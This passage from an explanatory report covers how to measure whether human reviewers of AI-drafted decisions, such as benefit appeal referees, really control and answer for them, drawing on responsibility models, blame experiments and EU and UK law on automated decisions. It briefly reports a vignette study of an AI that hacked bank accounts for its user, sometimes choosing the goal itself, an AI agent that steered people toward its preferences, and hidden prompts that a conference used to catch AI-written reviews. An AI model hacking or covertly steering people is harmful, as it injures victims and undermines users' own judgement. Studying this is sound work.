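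Ordinary work records are usually unsuitable for this analysis. An AI tool bases its advice on many of the same facts as the person, so well-qualified applicants tend to have both high ratings and a favourable recommendation. This leaves little data for a regression to separate the influence of the ratings from that of the advice. Assigning the advice at random solves this problem, but can only be done in a test.

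Policy capturing also describes how a person usually decides, so it can miss the reason for a single decision. A manager might reject one applicant for threatening a former colleague, and an equation based only on education, experience and personality fit would miss that. The equation can also miss facts that matter only in combination, such as lack of experience in applicants with little education. Twin cases are better for testing the reason given for a particular decision.

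### Defending the decision and tracing its wording

An evaluator can also ask the referee to defend her ruling against a counterargument, without access to the AI. Half the counterarguments should be sound and half should contain a flaw, such as a reference to a law that does not apply. If she revises 12 of 20 rulings after sound counterarguments and 2 of 20 after flawed ones, she can tell which objections matter. If she revises 12 and 11, she is probably giving way to pressure. An evaluator who used only sound counterarguments could not distinguish these cases, because she revises 12 rulings in both.

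Asking a referee to defend a ruling shows whether she understands it well enough to correct it, but a good defence doesn't prove that her reasons came before the decision. People in the choice-blindness experiments gave convincing reasons for choosing faces they had actually rejected, and a knowledgeable referee could similarly defend a draft she had signed without reading. The test also favours people who argue well.

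Researchers can also trace how much of the explanation comes from the AI's text. In Wu's study, coders who did not know whether a rater had noticed the swap compared each justification with both chatbot answers and decided which one it drew on. In an appeals office, coders could compare each ruling with the draft the referee saw and with another draft that reaches the same result by a different argument. The second draft is necessary because two people who read the same file will often mention the same facts.

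This coding involves judgement. Wu used language models as coders, and a second review reclassified 13 of the justifications that the models had first traced to the swapped answer. Overlap also misses influence that doesn't appear in the wording. As in Anthropic's trial, it can't show whether people found the argument convincing.

Randomly assigning the draft's argument gives stronger evidence. Suppose some appeals could be denied either because the worker gave no notice or because she had no good excuse. Every draft recommends denial, but a coin flip determines which reason it gives. If 70% of rulings cite lack of notice when the draft does, and 30% do when the draft cites the lack of a good excuse, the drafts have shifted the stated reason by 40 percentage points. If the referees deny the same share of appeals either way, the choice of argument affected their explanations more than their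 decisions.

### What it takes for a judgement to respond to reasons

Perturbation tests resemble an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they argue that people are responsible for what they do when it results from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. To respond to reasons, the process must be both *receptive*, meaning it recognises reasons in an understandable pattern, and *reactive*, meaning it can lead the person to act on them.

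A referee can be receptive to a reason without being reactive to it. She might read the twin with the phone record, write that the call counts in the worker's favour, and still sign the denial. Counting changed decisions measures only reactivity, so the evaluator should also check whether her written reasons mention the new fact. For Fischer and Ravizza, a process is reactive enough if it would lead the person to act differently in response to at least one sufficient reason. The office in the worked example might pass that test, even though its stated reasons rarely determined its rulings.

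The advice has to stay fixed because the process must be the person's own. If an AI rewrites its draft whenever the facts change, and a referee signs whatever it writes, her rulings will follow the facts closely. The referee and the tool together respond to reasons, but only because the tool does. Changing the facts while holding the draft fixed shows whether she would respond without the tool's help.

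*When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (Jing, 2026), which discusses scholarship in the humanities, puts more weight on what happens after a judgement. It argues that being responsible for a judgement involves being able to give reasons for it, answer objections, and revise or withdraw it when a counterexample succeeds. This does not require anyone to reveal their private thinking. A footnote, for example, lets readers return to the evidence and challenge the author's use of it, but only if a successful challenge can change the conclusion.

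The two views can disagree about the same ruling. Suppose a referee signs a denial because the draft recommends it, and only afterwards finds a sound reason for it. She would withdraw the ruling if someone refuted that reason. The reason did not produce her decision, but she can now answer for the decision in the way Jing describes. An evaluator can test this by showing her, after she has ruled, that the cited fact was wrong, much as a claimant challenging the decision would. A referee who changes few rulings in the twin test but withdraws most of them when corrected is open to objections, although she relies too much on others to raise them.

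### Reasons learned from the AI

People learn most of their reasons from teachers, colleagues and books, so a reason shouldn't be suspect just because it came from an AI. If a referee reads in an AI draft that a text message can count as notice, checks the rule and agrees, the argument seems no less hers than if a colleague had suggested it.

In *What Makes Creation Human?*, Cao (2026) defends a similar position about artists and writers who use AI. Their reasons often form while they work with the system, so asking who had the initial idea is a poor test of authorship. According to Cao, the person must be able to evaluate these new reasons, and the reasons must change later choices rather than only rationalise a finished result. The person must also be able to reject the direction the system offers and take the work elsewhere.

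An evaluator can adapt these conditions to test whether referees have adopted a reason they got from the AI as their own. Suppose half of the referees, chosen at random, see drafts that explain when a text message counts as notice. A month later, every referee decides 20 new appeals without AI. The text message should count as notice in ten of them but not in the other ten, because in those the worker sent it after the shift had ended.

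| Referees | Accepted valid messages (of 10) | Accepted late messages (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the argument | 4 | 2 |
| Saw it and understood it | 8 | 2 |
| Saw it and picked up a habit | 8 | 7 |

Referees in both of the last two rows learned something from the AI, but only those who understood the argument know when it doesn't apply. To test whether they can also reject the AI's recommendation, the evaluator can give them additional appeals in which the AI ignores a valid text message and recommends denial.

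Some evidence suggests that people consider an AI's reasons separately from its conclusions. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, the 121 participants most often wanted to consult the advisor that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite decision. They picked it 40% of the time, about 10 percentage points more often than the advisor that shared only their decision. This preference weakened when they chose advisors for new tasks. The study measured whom people wanted to consult, so it does not show that they would adopt the advisor's reasons.

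An AI's influence on the questions a person considers is harder to detect than its influence on their reasons. Requarth points out that a person can reject every suggestion an AI makes and still end up thinking about different questions. For example, a draft might discuss only a worker's attendance and never mention that her employer had moved her to night shifts. The referee's ruling could then respond correctly to changes in the attendance record, and the referee would pass a twin test of the stated reason. To detect this influence, the evaluator has to compare the facts cited by referees who receive drafts with those cited by referees who don't.

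### Reasons that experts cannot state

Experts often judge well without being able to explain how. An experienced radiologist may sense that a scan looks wrong before she can say why. A test that required her to name the decisive feature would penalize her for a skill that benefits patients. Cao accepts such tacit and perceptual judgements, as long as the person can still evaluate and act on them.

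Evaluators can use perturbation tests to study such judgements because the tests do not depend on what people say. Suppose the counts in the worked example had been 10 for the cited fact, 28 for an uncited fact, 4 for nothing and 8 for the AI advice. The referees' explanations would be just as inaccurate as before, but their decisions would depend on the case and hardly on the draft. An evaluator who only compared stated reasons with decisions would give both offices the same poor result. Finding the uncited fact that matters may take several attempts, and policy capturing can help by testing many facts at once.

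When a fact that a referee didn't cite has a large effect on her decisions, the evaluator has to ask whether it should. She might be responding to inconsistencies in the employer's records that she notices but cannot describe, or to the claimant's accent, and either would appear the same way in the results. If the correct decisions are known, the evaluator can check whether relying on the fact makes her decisions more accurate. Otherwise, somebody has to judge whether the fact is relevant.

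Even a good tacit judgement may not be enough for some jobs. A patient mainly needs the radiologist's diagnosis to be right, and a biopsy can later confirm whether it was. A claimant who loses an appeal needs a reason she can dispute, and she can't dispute a feeling that the referee can't put into words.

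## Measuring the person's control and the responsibility assigned to them

A review board overturns a denial that an AI tool drafted and a referee signed, and the agency wants to know whose mistake it was. That depends on how much the referee contributed to the ruling, how much she could have changed it, and who is held responsible for it.

### How much the person contributed

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure a person's contribution by how unpredictable the final decisions remain once the evaluator knows what the AI advised. They measure unpredictability as *entropy*. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain in advance has an entropy of 0. For a person who has the final say, the formula is

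contribution = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the final decision and Y is the AI advice. H(Z) is the entropy of the final decisions, and H(Z|Y) is the entropy that remains once the advice is known. Douer and Meyer call the result "causal responsibility" to distinguish it from the duties an organisation assigns to someone.

Suppose the AI recommends granting half of all appeals, and the referee departs from 10% of its recommendations of each kind. She then also grants half of the appeals, so the entropy of her rulings is 1 bit. Someone who knows the draft can predict her ruling 90% of the time, and the remaining entropy is

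−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.47 bits

Her score is 0.47/1, or 47%. But a referee who overrode the draft whenever a ten-sided die came up 1 would also score 47%. If she ignored the file and the draft and tossed a coin for every appeal, she would score 100%. The formula attributes to the person everything the advice doesn't explain, because the model assumes the system has no noise.

The evaluator can separate judgement from noise by giving the reviewer the same appeals again with only the surface details changed, as in a perturbation test. If the reviewer overrode ten drafts in 100 because of something in the files, she should override mostly the same ten again. If she overrode them at random, she will probably override only about one of those ten the second time.

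The score can also be too low. Suppose a referee never opens the drafts, and she and the tool each get 90% of appeals right, with unrelated errors. They agree on 82% of appeals because both are usually right. If half of the appeals deserve to succeed, she scores only 68%, although the tool had no influence on her. Assigning the advice at random, as in a flip-rate test, avoids this problem.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students who sorted items from a simulated factory into intact and defective. The students judged each item by the length of a rectangle and also saw an automated aid's classification. Half had rectangles that were easy to tell apart, which made them accurate judges, and half had harder ones. Everyone worked with both a weaker and a stronger aid. The predicted contributions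 are based on the assumption that people make the best possible use of the aid.

| Student | Aid | Predicted contribution | Measured contribution | Students' own rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Stronger | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Stronger | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

When they had the stronger aid, the less accurate students contributed almost four times as much as they should have. Their sensitivity to defects was 2.0, while the aid alone had a sensitivity of 2.3, so they would have made better decisions by copying it. An agency that required a minimum contribution score from its referees could therefore end up with worse rulings.

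Even a less accurate judge should contribute a lot if they care about different errors than the aid's designers do. When the aid is tuned to miss almost no defective items, and raises many false alarms as a result, the model's predicted contribution for the less accurate students rises from 12% to 73%. If an agency's tool is tuned to favour denials in order to prevent fraud, referees who worry more about wrongful denials should override it often, however accurate it is.

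### A denial that both would have reached

Entropy describes an average over many decisions, so it cannot show how much the referee contributed to one disputed ruling. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a measure for single outcomes:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the one being judged. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five supporters would have to switch before any one of the others could change the result alone, so k is 5 and each supporter has a degree of 1/6. Something that did not cause the outcome has a degree of 0.

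Suppose the referee's own reading of a file and the AI's draft both point to denial. How responsible she and the AI each are depends on how she combines the two.

| How the referee decides | Her own reading | The draft |
|---|---|---|
| Signs whatever the draft recommends | 0 | 1 |
| Ignores the draft | 1 | 0 |
| Denies if either points to denial | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Denies only if both point to denial | 1 | 1 |

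In the third row, the claimant would still have lost if the referee had read the file differently, because the draft was enough for a denial. One other thing has to change before her reading affects the outcome, so k is 1. The degrees in a row need not add up to 1, because they don't divide a fixed amount of responsibility.

The referee's signature has a degree of responsibility of 1 in every row, because the denial could not have gone out without it. An evaluator who applies the formula to the signature will find her fully responsible even for rulings she never read. To find out which row applies, the evaluator needs the referee's initial judgement and her decision on an otherwise identical case with the opposite draft.

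This measure also fits how people think about responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports an experiment in which a version of it predicted people's judgments of group members more accurately than checking only whether each member made a difference.

Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of blame* as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they knew before acting. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle is loaded and none of the marksmen knows which, the one who has it bears a responsibility of 1 and the others bear 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. A referee who knows only that one denial in 20 is wrong has a degree of blame of 0.05 when she signs a wrongful one. If she could have learned from a one-minute check of the cited law that the denial was 90% likely to be wrong, and she should have made that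 check, her degree of blame is 0.9. Whether she should have made it has to be judged separately. The definition also leaves out the person's intentions and the alternatives they had, which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for a moral verdict.

### Auditing control

The referee's control depends on what she could have done, whether or not she did it. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) define a driver's ability to take control as having the competence, skill and opportunity to do so, including enough time. A referee also needs permission to act. Douer and Meyer use the term "responsibility-authority double bind" for a role that has duties but lacks the authority to carry them out. An audit can therefore check for competence, skill, opportunity and permission.

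| Condition | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Minutes available, compared with minutes a careful review takes | Review takes longer than the schedule allows |
| Access to evidence | Which documents she can open, and whether she can see which ones the AI used | She sees only the AI's summary |
| Authority to refuse | Who can change the result, and how many of her overrides supervisors reverse | She can edit the wording but not the outcome |
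| Penalty for refusing | Extra time, paperwork and effect on her appraisal | Overriding costs her much more than accepting |

Penalties for overriding the AI are easy to overlook because the rules may not mention them. If an agency allows 20 minutes per appeal, a referee must finish 24 in an eight-hour day to meet her target. If rewriting a draft takes an extra hour, each override leaves her time for three fewer appeals. She has full authority to reject drafts, but she will miss her target whenever she does.

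The evaluator can then apply the audit to known errors. Suppose 100 drafts were wrong:

| Condition met | Wrong drafts remaining |
|---|---|
| She had time to check the relevant evidence | 70 |
| She could also open that evidence | 55 |
| The rules also let her change the result | 50 |
| Changing it also carried no penalty | 40 |

She corrected 30 of the last 40 and no others. Her record shows that she corrected only 30% of the AI's errors, but she corrected 75% of those she could correct without a penalty. Of the 70 errors that reached claimants, she had no real chance to correct 50, would have been penalized for correcting ten, and could easily have corrected the other ten. More training might help with the last ten, but the agency has to change the job to prevent most of the other 60.

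Written rules may overstate a referee's control, so the evaluator should also test it. One way is to give referees closed appeals, tell them that the draft ruling is wrong and what the right result is, and ask them to issue a corrected ruling under normal conditions. Referees don't have to notice the error in this test, so if they still fail to issue the right ruling, the problem lies in their time, access or authority.

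### Comparing the records of who must answer

Organisations record who must answer for a decision in several places, and these records may conflict. *Check the box!*, which studies AI in hiring, distinguishes responsibility for doing a task from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify the result. The evaluator should ask about both, because a referee might be responsible for checking the facts while her manager has to explain errors to the public.

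Suppose an AI tool skips a scanned letter and a referee signs a wrongful denial. The evaluator might find the following:

| Record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Referee's job description | She must verify all the facts in a ruling |
| Contract with the supplier | The agency accepts all liability for the content of drafts |
| System log | The letter never appeared on the referee's screen |
| Onlookers' blame ratings (0–100) | Referee 70, agency 50, supplier 35 |

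The job description and the contract assign responsibility, while the log shows how much control she had. In this case, she had a duty she could not carry out. Nobody was assigned to check that the tool had read every document, a check that would have prevented the error. To find such omissions, the evaluator can list every check a correct ruling requires and note whom each record makes responsible for it. Laws and court rulings may override these records.

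Onlookers' blame matters because it affects complaints, press coverage and disciplinary action. Researchers usually measure it with *vignettes*, short descriptions of an incident that participants read before rating how much they blame the people and systems involved. An evaluator could describe the wrongful denial and randomly tell half the participants that the referee had five minutes and the other half that she had 30. If both groups blame her equally, they are ignoring how much control she had.

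### How people divide cause and blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants read about an AI system that made money for its user by hacking bank accounts. The researchers varied who chose the goal and the method. Participants rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100.

| Who chose the goal and method | User as cause | AI as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
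|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose both | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI the method | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Most of the change came when the AI chose the method. Letting it choose the goal as well made hardly any difference. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to hack the accounts and the person did it, participants blamed the person more (about 87, compared with 57 for the AI). Participants also blamed the person more in the original story, where the person gave the order.

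The ratings also depended on who was mentioned in the story. Adding a careless developer lowered the user's ratings but hardly affected the AI's. In the version where the AI chose the method, describing the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, cut the user's rating as a cause from 51 to 25. An evaluator who leaves the supplier or the agency out of a story may therefore make the referee look more blameworthy than she would in a fuller account.

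When it is unclear who made a mistake, people seem to hold a human more responsible if the human's teammate is an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which a total of about 1,800 participants read about errors at a bank's lending desk, such as discrimination against applicants. Participants assigned a human employee 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when the employee's teammate was an AI than when it was another person. Even when participants imagined being the employee, the difference was 7 to 10 points. The researchers attribute the effect to a belief that AI systems have less autonomy than people. They did not preregister the studies, and participants did not risk losing a real job by accepting responsibility.

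Other studies complicate the pattern:

- Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who’s to Blame?*, found in three studies with 628 participants that people blamed whoever broke a norm, whether human or machine.
- In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), slightly less responsibility shifted to an AI adviser than to a human one when someone followed selfish advice (35.7 against 37.8).
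- Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that an AI-powered warning system in a car shared responsibility with the driver, while a purely mechanical one did not.

Onlookers sometimes take control into account when assigning responsibility. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, gave 300 people one of three accounts of a legal decision that turned out badly. When the AI only organised documents, participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7. The rating fell to 4.44 when the AI wrote a recommendation that the reviewer could revise, and to 3.87 when the reviewer only checked for obvious procedural errors. The AI's responsibility rating rose from 1.99 to 3.22 and then 4.76. The AI's role, the reviewer's authority and the chance to intervene all changed together across the accounts,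 so the study can't show which of these affected the ratings.

### Less credit, but no less blame

People who use an AI can get less credit for good work and still be blamed for bad work. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,802 people in four countries. Participants read about Robin, who wrote a blog post by hand, with a standard language model, or with a model trained on Robin's earlier writing, then skimmed the post and published it. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation. The table shows how the standard model changed ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with writing by hand.

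| Country | Credit for the useful post | Blame for the harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | +11.4 |
| United States | −24.7 | +5.5 (not significant) |
| China | −11.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |

A programming error removed the Singapore comparison with handwritten posts. Robin lost much less credit with the personalised model, and the remaining loss was not statistically significant in any of the three countries. Some participants explained that the model's output drew on Robin's own work. The researchers collected these ratings in 2023, and attitudes may have changed as more people have started using AI themselves.

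Blame may have stayed high because Robin was careless in every version. A referee who read an AI draft thoroughly and still missed an error might be blamed less. An evaluator could test this by varying both whether the referee used AI and how carefully she checked the draft.

If the same asymmetry holds in an agency, referees have a reason to hide how much they use the tool. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) describes interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists used AI widely but were reluctant to tell colleagues, who might see it as laziness or poor editing. Logs of AI use become less reliable when people have a reason to switch to private tools. An evaluator who depends on such logs should keep them out of performance appraisals.

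### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term compares the person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The person protects the reputation of the system and of the organisation behind it.

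Beckers and colleagues found evidence of this in a study of 250 people. Participants read about a car that had been driving itself without trouble, then suddenly signaled its driver to take over. The driver did not, and the car crashed. The driver had been paying attention in some versions and using the entertainment system or daydreaming in others.

Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash. But those who rated the driver as less able to avoid it did not assign the driver less responsibility. On a 100-point scale, the researchers estimated that participants assigned the driver about 65 points more responsibility than the car and 56 more than its manufacturer. Participants held daydreaming drivers about as responsible as those who had chosen to look at a screen.

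Some drivers may be responsible for losing control. We blame drunk drivers even though they can't react in time, because they chose to drink. The same reasoning applies fairly well to a driver who reads the news at the wheel, but less well to one whose mind wanders during a long stretch with nothing to do, since the car's design makes that likely. An audit should therefore record why a person lacked control. For example, a referee who rushes through her files because she spent the morning on her phone seems more responsible than one who rushes because her manager doubled her caseload.

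People may also be judging formal control more than practical ability. Beckers and colleagues cite earlier studies in which blame shifted to the car or its maker when the driver had no steering wheel or other way to override the car. In Liu and Li's study, the account with the lowest human responsibility also gave the reviewer the least authority. People may therefore still blame a reviewer who has a "reject" button but no time to use it.

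*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022) describes an experiment in which one participant worked with an automated aid while another watched. When the watchers judged the user's responsibility, they gave too little weight to the aid's capability. Douer and Meyer warn that managers may likewise hold users responsible for bad outcomes when the users had been right to trust the system. The users were also biased and blamed bad outcomes more on the system than on their own limitations, so neither group's account can replace an audit.

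The evaluator can look for a moral crumple zone by comparing the errors a person must answer for with those they could have corrected. The referee in the audit let 70 errors through, and 50 of them were beyond her control. If her job description makes her answerable for all 70, the agency is using her as a crumple zone for those 50.

### Responsibility gaps and unowned judgements

Sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a *responsibility gap*. If a system learns from data, its developers may not be able to predict a particular error, and its users may not be able to detect it. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* reports a similar concern about AI agents that form hypotheses, run experiments and write papers, because there may be no person who is clearly responsible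 for fabricated or biased results.

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, thinks responsibility gaps are less common than many ethicists fear. He argues that cars and military robots don't act independently of people, because humans start, supervise and manage what they do. He concludes that we should see their actions as collaborations and look for responsibility among the humans in charge. This argument is persuasive when the humans really do supervise the system. But when a supervisor cannot follow what the system does, assigning them responsibility makes them a crumple zone, taking the blame for actions they had little control over.

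An evaluator can test for a responsibility gap by listing everyone involved in an error and asking whether each could have foreseen and prevented it. In Nevada, the tool at times failed to gather information from every document. Its developers could have discovered this by testing it on long files, and the agency could have required such tests, so there would be no gap even if referees could not see the problem. Nyilasy and colleagues mention the opposite problem, "responsibility abundance", in which so many people could be responsible that it is hard to single anyone out. A gap exists only if no reasonable test or review would have caught the error. Even then, an agency can decide in advance who will correct the ruling and compensate the claimant, since repairing a harm doesn't require anyone to be at fault.

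A judgement can also lack an owner even when somebody is formally responsible for it. Ye uses the term *unowned judgment* for an AI-shaped decision or claim that nobody is prepared to stand behind. For example, a scientist may submit a peer review containing AI-generated objections that she can't evaluate or defend. Her name is on the review, but she can't respond if the paper's authors challenge one of those objections.

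Ye describes how ICML, a machine learning conference, used hidden prompts to catch reviewers who appeared to have broken a ban on AI, and rejected hundreds of submissions as a result. Such prompts can reveal that a reviewer used AI, but not whether the reviewer understood and agreed with what it wrote.

Ye proposes checkpoints for the judgements that matter most. At each one, somebody must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and take responsibility for corrections. An evaluator can test this by sampling signed rulings and asking the referee to do all four at each decision point. A referee might defend the denial but not know why the draft treated the absences as unexcused. No one would then own that finding of fact, even though she signed the ruling.

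### Whether felt ownership is evidence

It would be much easier to ask people whether a decision feels like their own. This would have worked reasonably well in Douer and Meyer's factory experiment, where the students' ratings of their own contribution put the four combinations of student and aid in the same order as the measured contributions. But the students saw each verdict from the aid separately from the rectangle, and learned after every item whether they had been right. In Anthropic's trial, the agent influenced participants through arguments, and they received no such feedback. Most participants felt that the recommendation was more their own than the agent's, although they had usually followed its preferences.

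Even in the factory experiment, the students' ratings depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on how much they had contributed. A referee might therefore report less ownership after reading an advertisement for the tool, without changing how she works. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants took on more responsibility when their imagined teammate was an AI, although the story gave them no more control.

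Liu and Li found a strong correlation, 0.81, between ratings of ownership and control. However, participants were rating a fictional reviewer after reading a story that described how much authority the reviewer had. The correlation may reflect little more than that description, so it doesn't establish that one rating is evidence of the other.

A direct test would vary control and the appearance of authorship separately. For example, an evaluator could give referees closed appeals to decide, each with a draft ruling. A random half of the referees could change the draft's result, while the rest could change only its wording. Within each group, half would see their own name at the top of the ruling. All the referees would then rate how much the ruling feels like theirs, from 1 to 7.

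| | Can change the result | Can change only the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Name on the ruling | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| No name on the ruling | 4.1 | 3.9 |

With these numbers, seeing her name raises a referee's ownership rating by 1.5 points, while real control raises it by only 0.2, so ownership ratings would be poor evidence of control. A small agency may not have enough referees for such an experiment. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) notes that many organisations have too few people in a given role even for a systematic survey.

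Felt ownership is also poor evidence of assigned responsibility. *Owning what one did not make*, which discusses creative work with AI, points out that feeling less answerable for a text doesn't remove anyone's duties, and that a publisher still has to check the text. Similarly, all four groups of referees would have the same job description, however much ownership they felt.

A referee who thinks of a ruling as her own may check it more carefully, or may become less willing to admit that it is wrong. The evaluator can test both possibilities by counting the documents each group of referees opens, then showing the referees proof of an error to see who corrects it.

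## What the law asks of human involvement and which measures can show it

Suppose a benefits agency in Europe adopts a tool like Nevada's. A referee signs a denial that the tool drafted, and the claimant argues that the software made the decision. The agency needs evidence that the referee did more than sign. The applicable laws don't specify a measure or a passing score, so the evaluator has to work out which results are relevant to each legal test.

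### Article 22 and "solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), reproduced in EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect, so the claimant's case may depend on whether the refusal was based "solely" on automated processing.

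The GDPR does not define how much human involvement is enough. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises guidelines from European regulators, which require the involvement to be more than symbolic and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), added in 2019 that reviewers should weigh the recommendation, consider all the available data and take other factors into account.

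A control audit can show whether the referee had authority. Her relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, measured on cases with known answers, are evidence of her competence. Perturbation tests can provide evidence of whether she considered the data.

However, these tests measure how a referee or an office usually decides, whereas Article 22 applies to a decision about one claimant. A perturbation test in March can't prove that a referee considered a particular file in June. For that, the agency needs records from the case itself, such as her initial judgement, the documents she opened and her notes. These records can show that she opened a letter but not that it affected her decision, so the agency needs the tests as well.

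### SCHUFA and scores that others rely on

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants would have little protection, because the lender often can't explain the score and the scoring company wouldn't have to.

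A supplier could therefore be making Article 22 decisions even if an agency's staff sign every ruling. The evaluator's task becomes measuring how strongly the score affected the result, rather than checking whether a person took part.

The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. This is an acceptance rate for low scores, so it can't show whether the banks would have refused the same people without the score. To test this, an evaluator could give loan officers closed applications with randomly assigned scores. If the officers approve 75% of applications with a high score and 15% of those with a low one, the flip rate is 60 percentage points. The Court did not say what figure would count as "strongly", so this result would support a legal argument but not settle it.

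### Uber and symbolic review

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what counts as real human review. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the company said its software made the first assessment and two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Under its protocols, the two had to analyse other facts as well as the software's findings.

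The court found that three of the decisions were solely automated. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced them, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers or heard their side. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account.

Fountain Court (2023), a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' side, quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". A lower court had accepted them as genuine. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures of the risk team speaking to a driver before deciding whether to make a block permanent.

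A written protocol was therefore not enough. Uber could have reported how many flagged drivers its team contacted and how many kept their accounts. If 30 of 100 drivers had kept their accounts, this would have shown that the team could change the outcome, but not that anyone had properly considered the other 70 cases.

An interview is imperfect evidence too, because a reviewer can listen to a driver and then confirm whatever the software recommended. A perturbation test could check for this by varying whether the driver offers a convincing explanation.

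A finding of human involvement can also deprive people of other rights. Metikoš points out that the court limited the right to an explanation of an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions. A company with a token reviewer may therefore avoid giving explanations unless somebody proves that the review is symbolic. Metikoš prefers the Austrian regulator's broader reading, because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes.

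In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026), so the case offers little guidance on how much review is enough. Uber is appealing. It says people are now involved in these decisions (Hennis, *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, 2026).

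Other Dutch cases from 2026 don't settle the question either. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summons in a collective claim, alleges that Uber also sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber again in January 2026, but that case was about whether drivers are employees (Eurofound, *Uber ruling*, 2026).

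### The United Kingdom's test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). The UK GDPR, still officially titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), now defines a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depended on profiling, the use of software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour.

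Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Article 22C allows other significant decisions to be solely automated if people receive information about the decision and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

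A British agency that can't show meaningful involvement may therefore still be acting lawfully if it provides the safeguards. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) distinguishes human review that determines whether a decision counts as solely automated from human review that the law requires an organisation to provide. An agency might do well at one and badly at the other. The test with sound and flawed counterarguments can show how well staff handle challenges.

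The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance published for consultation in March, lists five criteria for meaningful human involvement. It does not include methods for measuring them, but earlier tests are relevant to each.

| What the person should do or have | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Review the decision when this can still affect the outcome | Times of the review and of the notice to the claimant |
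| Be able to influence the outcome | Whether she can issue a corrected ruling when told that a draft is wrong |
| Have discretion and authority to change the decision | Control audit, including penalties for overriding |
| Understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Forecasts of the AI's errors, and tests with out-of-scope cases |
| Take the relevant data and factors into account | Documents opened, and perturbation tests |

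The ICO expects people to apply these criteria to every decision, and it expects organisations to record how the person was involved. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement.

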